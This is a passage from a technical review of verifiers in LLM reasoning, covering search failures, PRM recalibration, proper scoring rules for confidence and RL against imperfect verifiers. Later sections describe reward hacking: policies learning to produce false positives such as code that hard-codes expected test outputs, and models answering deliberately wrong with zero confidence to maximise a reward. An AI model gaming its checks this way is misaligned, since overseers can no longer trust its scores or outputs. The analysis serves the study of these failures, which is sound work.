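These verifiers are mathematical constructions, and the differences in the experiments were milder. Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to individual GSM8K questions. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results with up to three samples, then diverged. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples but differed with more. Rejection sampling, which returns the first answer scoring above a cutoff, was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but it has the same limit. Their theory suggests that training a policy against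 the verifier may have that limit too.

### Search that discards good prefixes

Beam search selects at every step, so it has more chances to discard every good prefix. If a PRM keeps at least one good prefix in 95% of rounds, and its mistakes are independent, a ten-round search ends with a good prefix only about 60% of the time.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter policies. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of success from each partial solution, and the other was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution was correct. With one solution per GSM8K problem, PRM-guided search led sampling by more than 20 points. With 16 solutions it was behind,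 and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH it trailed by nearly 30 points.

The losses grew with difficulty, even though the method is meant to help with hard problems. At 32 solutions, search guided by the success estimates trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the loss on that level rose to 33 points.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues ran rollouts from the prefixes and called a prefix valid if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by success estimates, the verifier had at some point discarded every valid prefix. Because one lucky rollout was enough to make a prefix valid, some of these prefixes probably rarely led to the right answer.

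The comparison also favours repeated sampling because coverage assumes that something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer at the end. If the same weak verifier has to pick, it may pass over many of the extra right answers that sampling finds. The study therefore shows that search loses right answers, but not which method gives a user the better final answer.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of final answers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The first experiments guided beam search by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds its own text. When the beam widened from one path to four, accuracy changed by 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9 for Mistral-7B. Both drops are less than 1.5 times their standard error, so the results are stronger evidence that search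 failed to help than that it did harm.

They explain the losses with a version of the optimizer's curse. One right candidate competes with $n-1$ wrong ones, and each score has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the wrong scores gets a bonus of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ simply from being the highest. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality, the bonus exceeds it once the number of candidates passes

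$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is about 8 when $\Delta$ is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise.

Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't support their conclusion that search beyond this point does worse than taking a single sample. In the model, the right candidate is still more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one, so picking the top score cannot be worse than picking at random. Equal, independent noise also gives a concave ROC curve, and Dorner and colleagues rule out a decline in best-of-N performance for such curves. This kind of noise explains diminishing returns, but a decline requires a scorer that systematically ranks certain wrong answers above right ones, as perplexity plausibly does with fluent mistakes.

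### Better verifiers, voting and weaker trust

These problems may come from bad verifiers, and Dalal and colleagues' results support that explanation. When they replaced perplexity with a PRM and changed nothing else, widening the beam to four paths raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. They did not test wider beams, so it is unclear where the gains from the PRM would stop. *T1* (2025) uses external tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves in a simplified setting that best-of-N becomes more accurate when the verifier rejects more of them.

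However, a stronger model is not always a better verifier. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the answers a judge accepted were right. Using GPT-4o as the judge closed about three quarters of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. But when the model generating the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

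Voting among the accepted samples can exceed the ceiling with the same verifier. In the example where the policy is right 10% of the time, the right answer gets 90 accepted votes out of a thousand samples, and the wrong answers get 90 in total. If those 90 are split between two or more wrong answers, the right answer has the most votes, and with enough samples it wins almost every time. At a success rate of 2%, the right answer has 18 accepted votes against 98, and wins only if no single wrong answer gets more than 18. Voting fails when the policy often repeats the same mistake and the verifier keeps accepting it.

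Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that low-compute verifiers that output only a score, combined with voting, can match or beat verifiers that write out their reasoning when both approaches use the same amount of compute.

The remaining option is to trust the scores less. Yu and colleagues stopped keeping the top eight of 64 prefixes and used a random draw that favoured high scores instead. The share of rounds in which a valid prefix survived rose by about 2 points on GSM8K, up to 6 on MATH and up to 12 on kinds of problems missing from the training data. On the hardest of these, the best setting nearly ignored the scores, so ranking by score apparently kept a valid prefix less often than choosing at random would have. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the random draw also improves final answers.

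Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) observe in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that seemingly harmless verifier errors can ruin standard decoding methods, and they study backtracking as a remedy.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine random selection with voting. Their target is to sample each solution with a probability proportional to

$$P(\text{solution}) \times V(\text{solution})^{\alpha},$$

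where $P$ is the policy's own probability of writing it, $V$ is the verifier's score and $\alpha$ sets the degree of trust. At $\alpha = 0$ the scores have no effect. At $\alpha = 1$, a perfectly calibrated verifier would make the system sample exactly as the policy does when it is right. Higher values put more weight on high scores than calibration justifies, and as $\alpha$ grows the system approaches always taking the top score.

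The policy proposes one step at a time. The system accepts each step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for the step's validity and one for the chance of success from there. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, the method was more accurate on average than beam search and than voting weighted by verifier scores. The policies had only 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and the main verifier had 7 billion, so it is unclear how much a policy stronger than its verifier would gain.

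## Recalibrating a verifier, and what that buys

Recalibration adjusts a verifier's scores to match observed outcomes more closely. It needs a calibration set, which for a PRM usually means solution prefixes labeled with success rates from rollouts. The simplest methods map the verifier's existing scores to new ones. Others retrain part of the verifier, which takes more work but lets the correction depend on the problem.

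### Remapping finished scores

Many PRMs compute one number for "good" and one for "bad" and turn the difference $d$ into the score $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Temperature scaling divides $d$ by a constant $T$, chosen to minimise the error on the calibration set. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it cannot correct a score of 0.9 on prefixes that the policy completes correctly one time in ten.

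Platt scaling removes that restriction by replacing $d$ with $ad + b$ and fitting both constants. *WildReward* (2026) applied it to a reward model that picks the better of two responses. With the constants fitted on half of a benchmark, the ECE on the other half was 0.028. This is very good, but fitting and testing on two halves of the same benchmark is the easiest case for any remapping.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the success rate drops. If four equal groups, in order of score, succeed 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the time, the middle two merge and both get a score of 0.45. Histogram binning divides the score range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and replaces each score with the success rate in its interval.

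All these methods give the same new score to any two cases that had the same old one. Lowering the example verifier's score of 0.9 to 0.8, for instance, leaves it wrong for both the easy and the hard problems among those 600 answers. In general, if $q$ is the true success probability and $f$ is any remapping of the score $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s) - q)^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid s)\big].$$

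The right-hand side measures how much the true success probability varies among cases with the same score. For these 600 answers it is 0.045, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.21, and more calibration data would not reduce it. On a benchmark with only hard problems, the new score of 0.8 would always be 0.30 too high.

Park and colleagues saw this pattern when they tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on PRMs. The methods often helped with weak policies on MATH, where nearly all the scores were too high, but typically failed on AIME. The inequality explains the failure of all three. Park and colleagues instead attribute it to the methods shifting or rescaling all scores uniformly, which is true of temperature scaling, but isotonic regression and binning can raise some scores while lowering others.

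Remapping also cannot add information that the score lacks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward model trained on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its output, converted directly to a probability, was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. There was little reason to expect an accurate probability, because training on pairs normally fixes only the difference between two scores. A model asked directly whether an answer was correct gave better probabilities with no calibration labels than either of two baselines did with 1,600. Better here means a better Brier score and log loss, which also depend on how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

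### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues' method retrains part of the PRM. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 500 questions from the MATH training set, and the method estimates the success rate of every prefix from eight rollouts. At 20 steps per solution, that is 640,000 rollouts. The method fits a separate version of the PRM for each policy, so the same question, with no solution steps yet, can get different scores for different policies.

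The retraining replaces the PRM's output layer with three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, all starting at the original score. It then adjusts only this layer and a small number of parameters added to every fourth layer of the model. The model can still produce the original score in the same pass as the three quantiles.

For a quantile level $\beta$, a prediction $r$ and an observed success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

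$$\beta \max(0,\, \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r - \tilde p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Raising $r$ slightly increases the loss in proportion to $1-\beta$ for each observed rate below $r$ and reduces it in proportion to $\beta$ for each one above. These effects balance when a share $\beta$ of the observed rates lies below $r$, so the 10% output is a cautious lower bound. Park and colleagues use the 50% output, the median, to measure calibration.

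A lower bound matters when prefixes that look alike have different chances of success. Suppose half of them succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. An estimate of 0.5 is right on average, but a sampling budget based on it is far too small for the second half. The 10% quantile is 0.1, and a budget based on that is large enough for both halves.

Noise in the rollouts makes the bound even more cautious. If the true success probability is 0.2, there is a 17% chance that all eight rollouts fail, so the 10% quantile of the observed rate is zero. The same holds for any prefix with a success probability below about 0.25, so even a PRM that could predict the success probability exactly would learn a lower bound of zero for these prefixes.

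### Errors before and after

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for the Qwen PRM, before and after recalibration.

| Policy | MATH, ECE | MATH, ACE | AIME, ECE | AIME, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.29 |
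| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.39 → 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.37 → 0.13 |

Recalibration lowers ECE in every row, most of all for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. The gains on MATH are small for the policies that already had low errors, and ACE for Qwen-2.5-7B rises from 0.098 to 0.123. That rise is doubtful because the published ECE and ACE on MATH before recalibration agree to four decimal places for all six policies. Two differently weighted averages would almost never match that closely, so one column may be a copy of the other.

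A low ECE on AIME is weak evidence that the recalibrated PRM can tell which prefixes will succeed, because a scorer that gave every AIME prefix a zero would have an ECE equal to the mean success rate, which is also low. Judging by how often the policies solve AIME problems, that ECE would be about 0.09 for both Qwen-2.5 policies, 0.08 for R1-Llama-8B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The recalibrated PRM does no better than this for any of these four policies, and clearly does better only for R1-Qwen-7B, with 0.07 against about 0.14. The PRM did learn from MATH questions alone to give AIME problems low scores, which the remapping methods mostly failed to do.

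Qiao and colleagues compared their own method with quantile regression and the three remapping methods on problems with images. All the methods used the same held-out fifth of the data for calibration. Their method, which combines several reward models with a second network fitted on the calibration data, had the lowest errors on every benchmark.

### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantile levels before training, and because the loss treats each level separately, the 60% quantile can come out lower than the 50% quantile. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems with conditional optimal transport, which learns the whole quantile function at once.

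Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while minimizing the average squared distance that values move. For values on a line, this preserves their order, so the lowest tenth of the first distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the second, and so on. Ma and colleagues leave the PRM unchanged and transport its scores to observed success rates, and the resulting map gives the quantiles of the success rate. The map is conditional because it also depends on the PRM's internal activations for the prefix. It is the slope of a convex function represented by a neural network. Such a slope never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross.

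The table shows the average change in ECE over the six policies, with positive numbers meaning that calibration got worse.

| PRM | MATH, transport | MATH, quantile regression | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −70% | −47% | −52% | −25% |
| ReasonEval | −26% | −23% | −33% | −20% |
| Math-Shepherd | −9% | +1% | +48% | +56% |

Transport did better in every column, but the quantile regression in this test was only a linear layer on frozen activations. Park and colleagues fine-tune inside the PRM, so the table does not show that transport beats their method. The MATH figures also include questions used in training. Even in the best case, a lot of error remains. With the Qwen PRM, R1-Qwen-7B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.77 to 0.42. This drop can't be compared with Park and colleagues' drop from 0.51 to 0.07, since the two papers report different ECEs before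 recalibration.

Transport clearly failed for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, raising its ECE from 0.22 to 0.54 for R1-Llama-8B on AIME. The cause was probably the direction of the PRM's errors. On MATH, it mostly underestimated R1-Llama-8B, so the correction had to raise its scores. On AIME, the scores were already too high, and raising them made the error worse. Ma and colleagues say instead that their method inherits the PRM's ranking quality and fails when the PRM's signals are unreliable. That seems less likely, because ReasonEval improved in their own results even though it was much worse at choosing answers in Park and colleagues' tests.

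### Learning from counts

BetaPRM, the model from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, learns its mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$ from counts, K successes in N = 16 rollouts. If we draw a success probability from the Beta distribution that $\mu$ and $\kappa$ define and then draw K from a binomial distribution with that probability, the chance of each count is

$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B\big(K + \mu\kappa,\; N - K + (1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa\big)},$$

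where $B$ is the Beta function. Training adjusts $\mu$ and $\kappa$ to make the observed counts as probable as possible.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.75. With a very large $\kappa$, the formula gives a 23% chance of 12 successes and a 0.003% chance of 4. With $\kappa = 4$, the chances are 9% and 1.5%. A large $\kappa$ therefore lowers the loss only where $\mu$ is usually close to the observed rate.

Using counts instead of ratios makes little difference by itself, because with 16 rollouts for every prefix, the ordinary cross-entropy loss on K/16 already equals a binomial likelihood up to constants. The new element is $\kappa$, which an additional loss term lowers where $\mu$ disagrees with the observed rate. Removing this term lowered best-of-16 accuracy by one point.

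The experimenters used BetaPRM to choose among 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems with images. Accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model. Some of this gain may come from the selection rule, which subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps. The two kinds of PRM were about equally good at finding wrong steps.

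The reliability estimate can also direct further sampling. The system draws a few solutions and stops if one is reliably ahead of the rest. Otherwise, it takes the strongest rival and cuts it at the first step whose cautious score is too low, or at the least certain step if no score is too low. It then samples new continuations from the steps before the cut. With a limit of 16 solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than fixed best-of-16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate.

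Without early stopping, the adaptive version was never more accurate than fixed best-of-16 and was usually less accurate. Stopping early probably helped because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong solution to get the top score. All these results concern accuracy and compute, so they are only indirect evidence that $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are calibrated.

### Setting a sampling budget

The most direct use of a calibrated score is in Park and colleagues' formula for the sampling budget, which has a short derivation. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all N samples are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. To have at least one right answer with probability $C$, we need

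$$(1-p)^N \le 1 - C .$$

We take logarithms and divide by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

At C = 0.99, a success probability of 0.2 requires 21 samples. If a PRM scores such a question 0.9, the system draws only 2 samples and has a 36% chance of at least one right answer. Scoring a 0.9 question at 0.2 wastes 19 samples but does not reduce the chance of a right answer. For this reason, Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile in the formula rather than the median. They also cap the budget at 64 samples.

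Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule. They use part of the calibration set to measure how often the lower bound is too high, which gives the share of new cases where it will hold. If that share is 90%, at least one sample is right in at least 0.99 × 0.90 = 89% of cases. The proof assumes an unlimited budget and new questions from the same source as the calibration set, so it does not cover AIME. They state the guarantee for each input, but the underlying theorem covers only the average over inputs.

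The next table compares fixed best-of-64 with the adaptive version, using recalibrated scores from the Qwen PRM.

| Policy | MATH, 64 samples | MATH, adaptive | Share of samples used | AIME, 64 samples | AIME, adaptive | Share of samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
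| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

With the original scores, the rule drew barely more than one sample per question, and accuracy was almost the same as with a single attempt. Recalibration gave sensible budgets on MATH, where the system saved 36% to 77% of the samples and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. It used about a quarter as many samples on the easiest of the five difficulty levels as on the hardest. A fixed budget of 15 or 20 samples might also have come close to the accuracy of 64 samples, so the table does not show how much of the saving requires adaptive budgets.

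On AIME, the system used nearly the whole sample budget. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, but using 4% fewer samples can hardly explain such a drop. The 64-sample accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 60, so they seem to come from a single draw, while the adaptive accuracies are averages over 100 trials. For Llama-3.2-1B, both versions used 64 samples on every question and still differed by one problem. The gains and losses on AIME are therefore probably mostly noise.

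The large AIME budgets result from both the rule and the noisy labels. The rule prescribes more than 64 samples whenever the lower bound is below about 0.07. With eight rollouts per prefix, the ideal lower bound is zero for any success probability under about 0.25, so a question that needs 21 samples can get all 64. The rule also assigns the most samples to questions that the policy may never solve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, and mention saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a stronger model as alternatives.

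Ma and colleagues use the whole distribution of success probabilities instead of one quantile. They choose the smallest number of samples, $N$, for which the average chance of at least one correct answer reaches $C$. If the success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, that takes 38 samples at $C = 0.99$. Using only the mean of 0.5 would give 7, and using only the lower bound of 0.1 would give 44. With this rule, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best accuracy on MATH using about a tenth of the 64 samples.

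Sometimes the original scores are good enough. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's original scores, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4% on MATH using an average of 5.5 samples, close to the 84.6% it reached with 64. With recalibrated scores, it used slightly more samples and reached only 83.5%. Recalibration did help the weak Llama-3.2-1B, raising its accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, though with about 41 samples per question.

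Park and colleagues also applied the budget rule to beam search, where it limits how many prefixes survive or how many continuations each one gets. R1-Llama-8B solved 70.2% of MATH problems with the fixed search and 85.4% with an adaptive search that did 40% as much generation. A gain this large suggests that the fixed search was doing harm, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments. However, the result comes from one run, and the search used the PRM only at every fifth step to save time.

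### Rewarding honest confidence

Many language-model verifiers write their confidence as part of their answer. Developers can train this with reinforcement learning, but the reward has to make an honest number the most profitable one. Let $p$ be the probability that the verdict is right, $c$ the stated confidence, $f(c)$ the reward if the verdict is right and $g(c)$ the reward if it is wrong. The expected reward is

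$$p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

A scoring rule is proper if the expected reward, $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$, is highest at $c = p$ for every $p$. The negative Brier score, with $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, is proper because the slope of its expected reward is $2(p-c)$, so the expected reward rises with the confidence $c$ until $c$ reaches $p$ and then falls. The log score, $\ln c$ if right and $\ln(1-c)$ if wrong, is also proper.

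Rules that look reasonable can fail this test. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a verifier to judge whether a source supports a claim. Part of its reward is +0.15 times the stated confidence if the verdict is right and −0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong. The expected value of that part is

$$0.15\,pc - 0.10\,(1-p)\,c = c\,(0.25p - 0.10).$$

This is linear in $c$, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 whenever $p$ is above 0.4. A verdict with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.025 on average at full confidence and 0.0125 at the calibrated confidence of 0.5. Because the verifier chooses between only two labels, the likelier one is right at least half the time. If the verifier picks that label, full confidence always earns the most.

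Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by saying that a confident error should be penalized more than a confident correct answer is rewarded, but the weights do the opposite. Swapping the weights would not help much, because it would only move the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. Yuan and colleagues describe the verifier's confidence as calibrated, but their main tests measure its verdicts and the structure of its output. Their examples include confidences of 0.85 and 0.92, so training did not push every stated confidence to 1. The confidence term is a small part of the total reward, and training lasted only 350 steps.

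Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test. For smooth rewards, honest confidence can be optimal only if

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

for every $p$ between 0 and 1. SEVA's term satisfies this only at p = 0.4. Their theorem also requires that $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows, and that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence.

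The last condition matters when the model also writes the answer it rates. Under the negative Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the maximum, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success and 50% confidence earns −0.25. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. The log score had the same effect.

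Adding 1 for a correct answer solves the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this combined reward, which Damani and colleagues introduced. With honest confidence, its expected value is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which always increases with $p$, so the model gains by answering as well as it can. The size of the penalty is critical. If the Brier term counts double, the expected value becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative below p = 0.5, and giving up on such questions earns more than trying.

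Tan and colleagues saw this on a question-answering dataset after removing some of its source texts. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The harm is not inevitable, since the double Brier penalty made almost no difference on one of the two mathematics datasets.

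A proper scoring rule can also penalize an overestimate more than an equal underestimate, which matters when a model learns imperfectly. Tan and colleagues built proper rules that varied in this balance, and models trained with harsher penalties for overconfidence were generally less overconfident. On the other mathematics dataset, however, training with the rule that penalized overconfidence most reduced accuracy on the easiest problems to 33%, compared with 53% when training rewarded correctness alone.

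A verifier that only rates other models' solutions cannot raise its reward by answering badly, because it does not control whether the solutions are right. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained such a verifier to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. Before training, it gave high ratings to almost everything. The reward was a log score, but to avoid extreme values they first converted the rating $v$ to $0.1 + 0.08v$. The log score makes it optimal for this converted number to equal the true chance $p$, so for chances between 0.1 and 0.9 the best rating is

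$$v = \frac{p - 0.1}{0.08}.$$

A solution with an 80% chance of being right should therefore get 8.75, and any solution with a chance of 90% or more should get 10. Reading 8.75 out of 10 as 87.5% overestimates the chance, but the conversion formula recovers the correct 80%.

Garg and colleagues used the ratings to decide when to sample more solutions. Their system starts with two and draws more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. On the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B reached 77% accuracy this way, using three quarters as many tokens as majority voting.

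## What happens when a model is trained against an overconfident verifier

Best-of-N can only pick from answers that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so answers that the verifier wrongly accepts can become more common. A verifier that accepts slightly too many answers at first can therefore end up badly wrong. Whether this happens depends more on the kind of errors the verifier makes than on how many it makes.

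### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This is reward overoptimization, in which a higher verifier score comes with a lower true reward beyond some point.

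They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance.

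Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies. A penalty on KL divergence, which GRPO also uses, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a newer law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It fits with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99% for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion.

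These laws describe how much true reward a policy gains or loses, but not which of the verifier's mistakes cause the change. The effects of particular mistakes are easier to study with verifiers that only accept or reject.

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate $\rho^-$, and its errors depend on nothing about the answer except whether it is right. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

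$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has $J = 0$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference in reward between right and wrong answers can guide the policy.

$J$ doesn't measure overconfidence, because both kinds of error lower it equally. $J$ is 0.50 for the language-model verifier tested on MATH-500 and 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM, based on the error rates given earlier, although the first tends to accept too many answers and the second too few.

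Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what $J$ does to GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a wrong answer with probability $w$, and this probability changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. As long as $J$ stays positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

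That estimate understates the harm false negatives do late in training. In the same model, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. With false negatives, cutting the remaining error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. On a fixed budget, this delay would mean lower final accuracy.

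Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In the results that Gupta and Joshi list, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. At $J = 0.3$, it was only 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

One reason false positives do more harm than false negatives here is in the formula. The average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$. Suppose 85% of answers are wrong. A verifier with a false positive rate of $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^- = 0.6$ gives a difference of 0.85, but swapping the two rates reduces it to 0.63. Accepting many wrong answers makes the rewards more variable, which increases $\sigma$ and weakens the training signal.

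Some models tolerate random errors much less than this theory implies. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped, although $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate. Flipping 40% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on 500 MATH problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Real verifiers usually accept particular kinds of wrong answer, so the false positive rate rises as the policy produces more of them. If that rate approaches 1, $J$ falls to zero or below even if it started high, so the $J$ measured before training is a poor predictor of the outcome.

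Training against an overconfident verifier does not always make its errors worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. The verifier was overconfident throughout, but the policy did not learn to exploit it, and the amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when false positives take a growing share of the accepted answers. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training against an automatic check.) They divide answers into correct ones, false positives and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes that group more probable. Call these directions $g_C$, $g_F$ and $g_R$, and let $q$ be the share of accepted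 answers that are false positives. The share grows exactly when

$$(g_F - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_R) \;+\; q\,\lVert g_F - g_C\rVert^2 \;>\; 0 .$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct answers. For example, training on unit tests might teach a policy to give more weight to the listed test inputs. That would make correct programs slightly more likely and programs that hard-code the expected outputs much more likely.

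The second term, hack bias, arises because false positives also earn reward, so training shifts the policy towards them in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and it increases with $q$.

If leakage is negative, the two terms oppose each other and there can be a tipping point. With a leakage of −0.2 and a squared distance of 1, the share shrinks when it is below 20% and grows when it is above 20%. The tipping point moves because the directions change as the policy changes.

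Correct answers can become more common even as the share of false positives among accepted answers grows. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%. If the share of false positives rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers increase from 45% to 48% of the total. If the share rises to 30% instead, correct answers fall to 42%. The average reward is 0.60 in both cases, and Moya and colleagues prove that nothing else in the verifier's own feedback can distinguish the two.

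The analysis assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group and estimates the gradient from small samples, so the condition helps explain the mechanism but does not reliably predict the outcome of a real run.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested each on 500 new problems.

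| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
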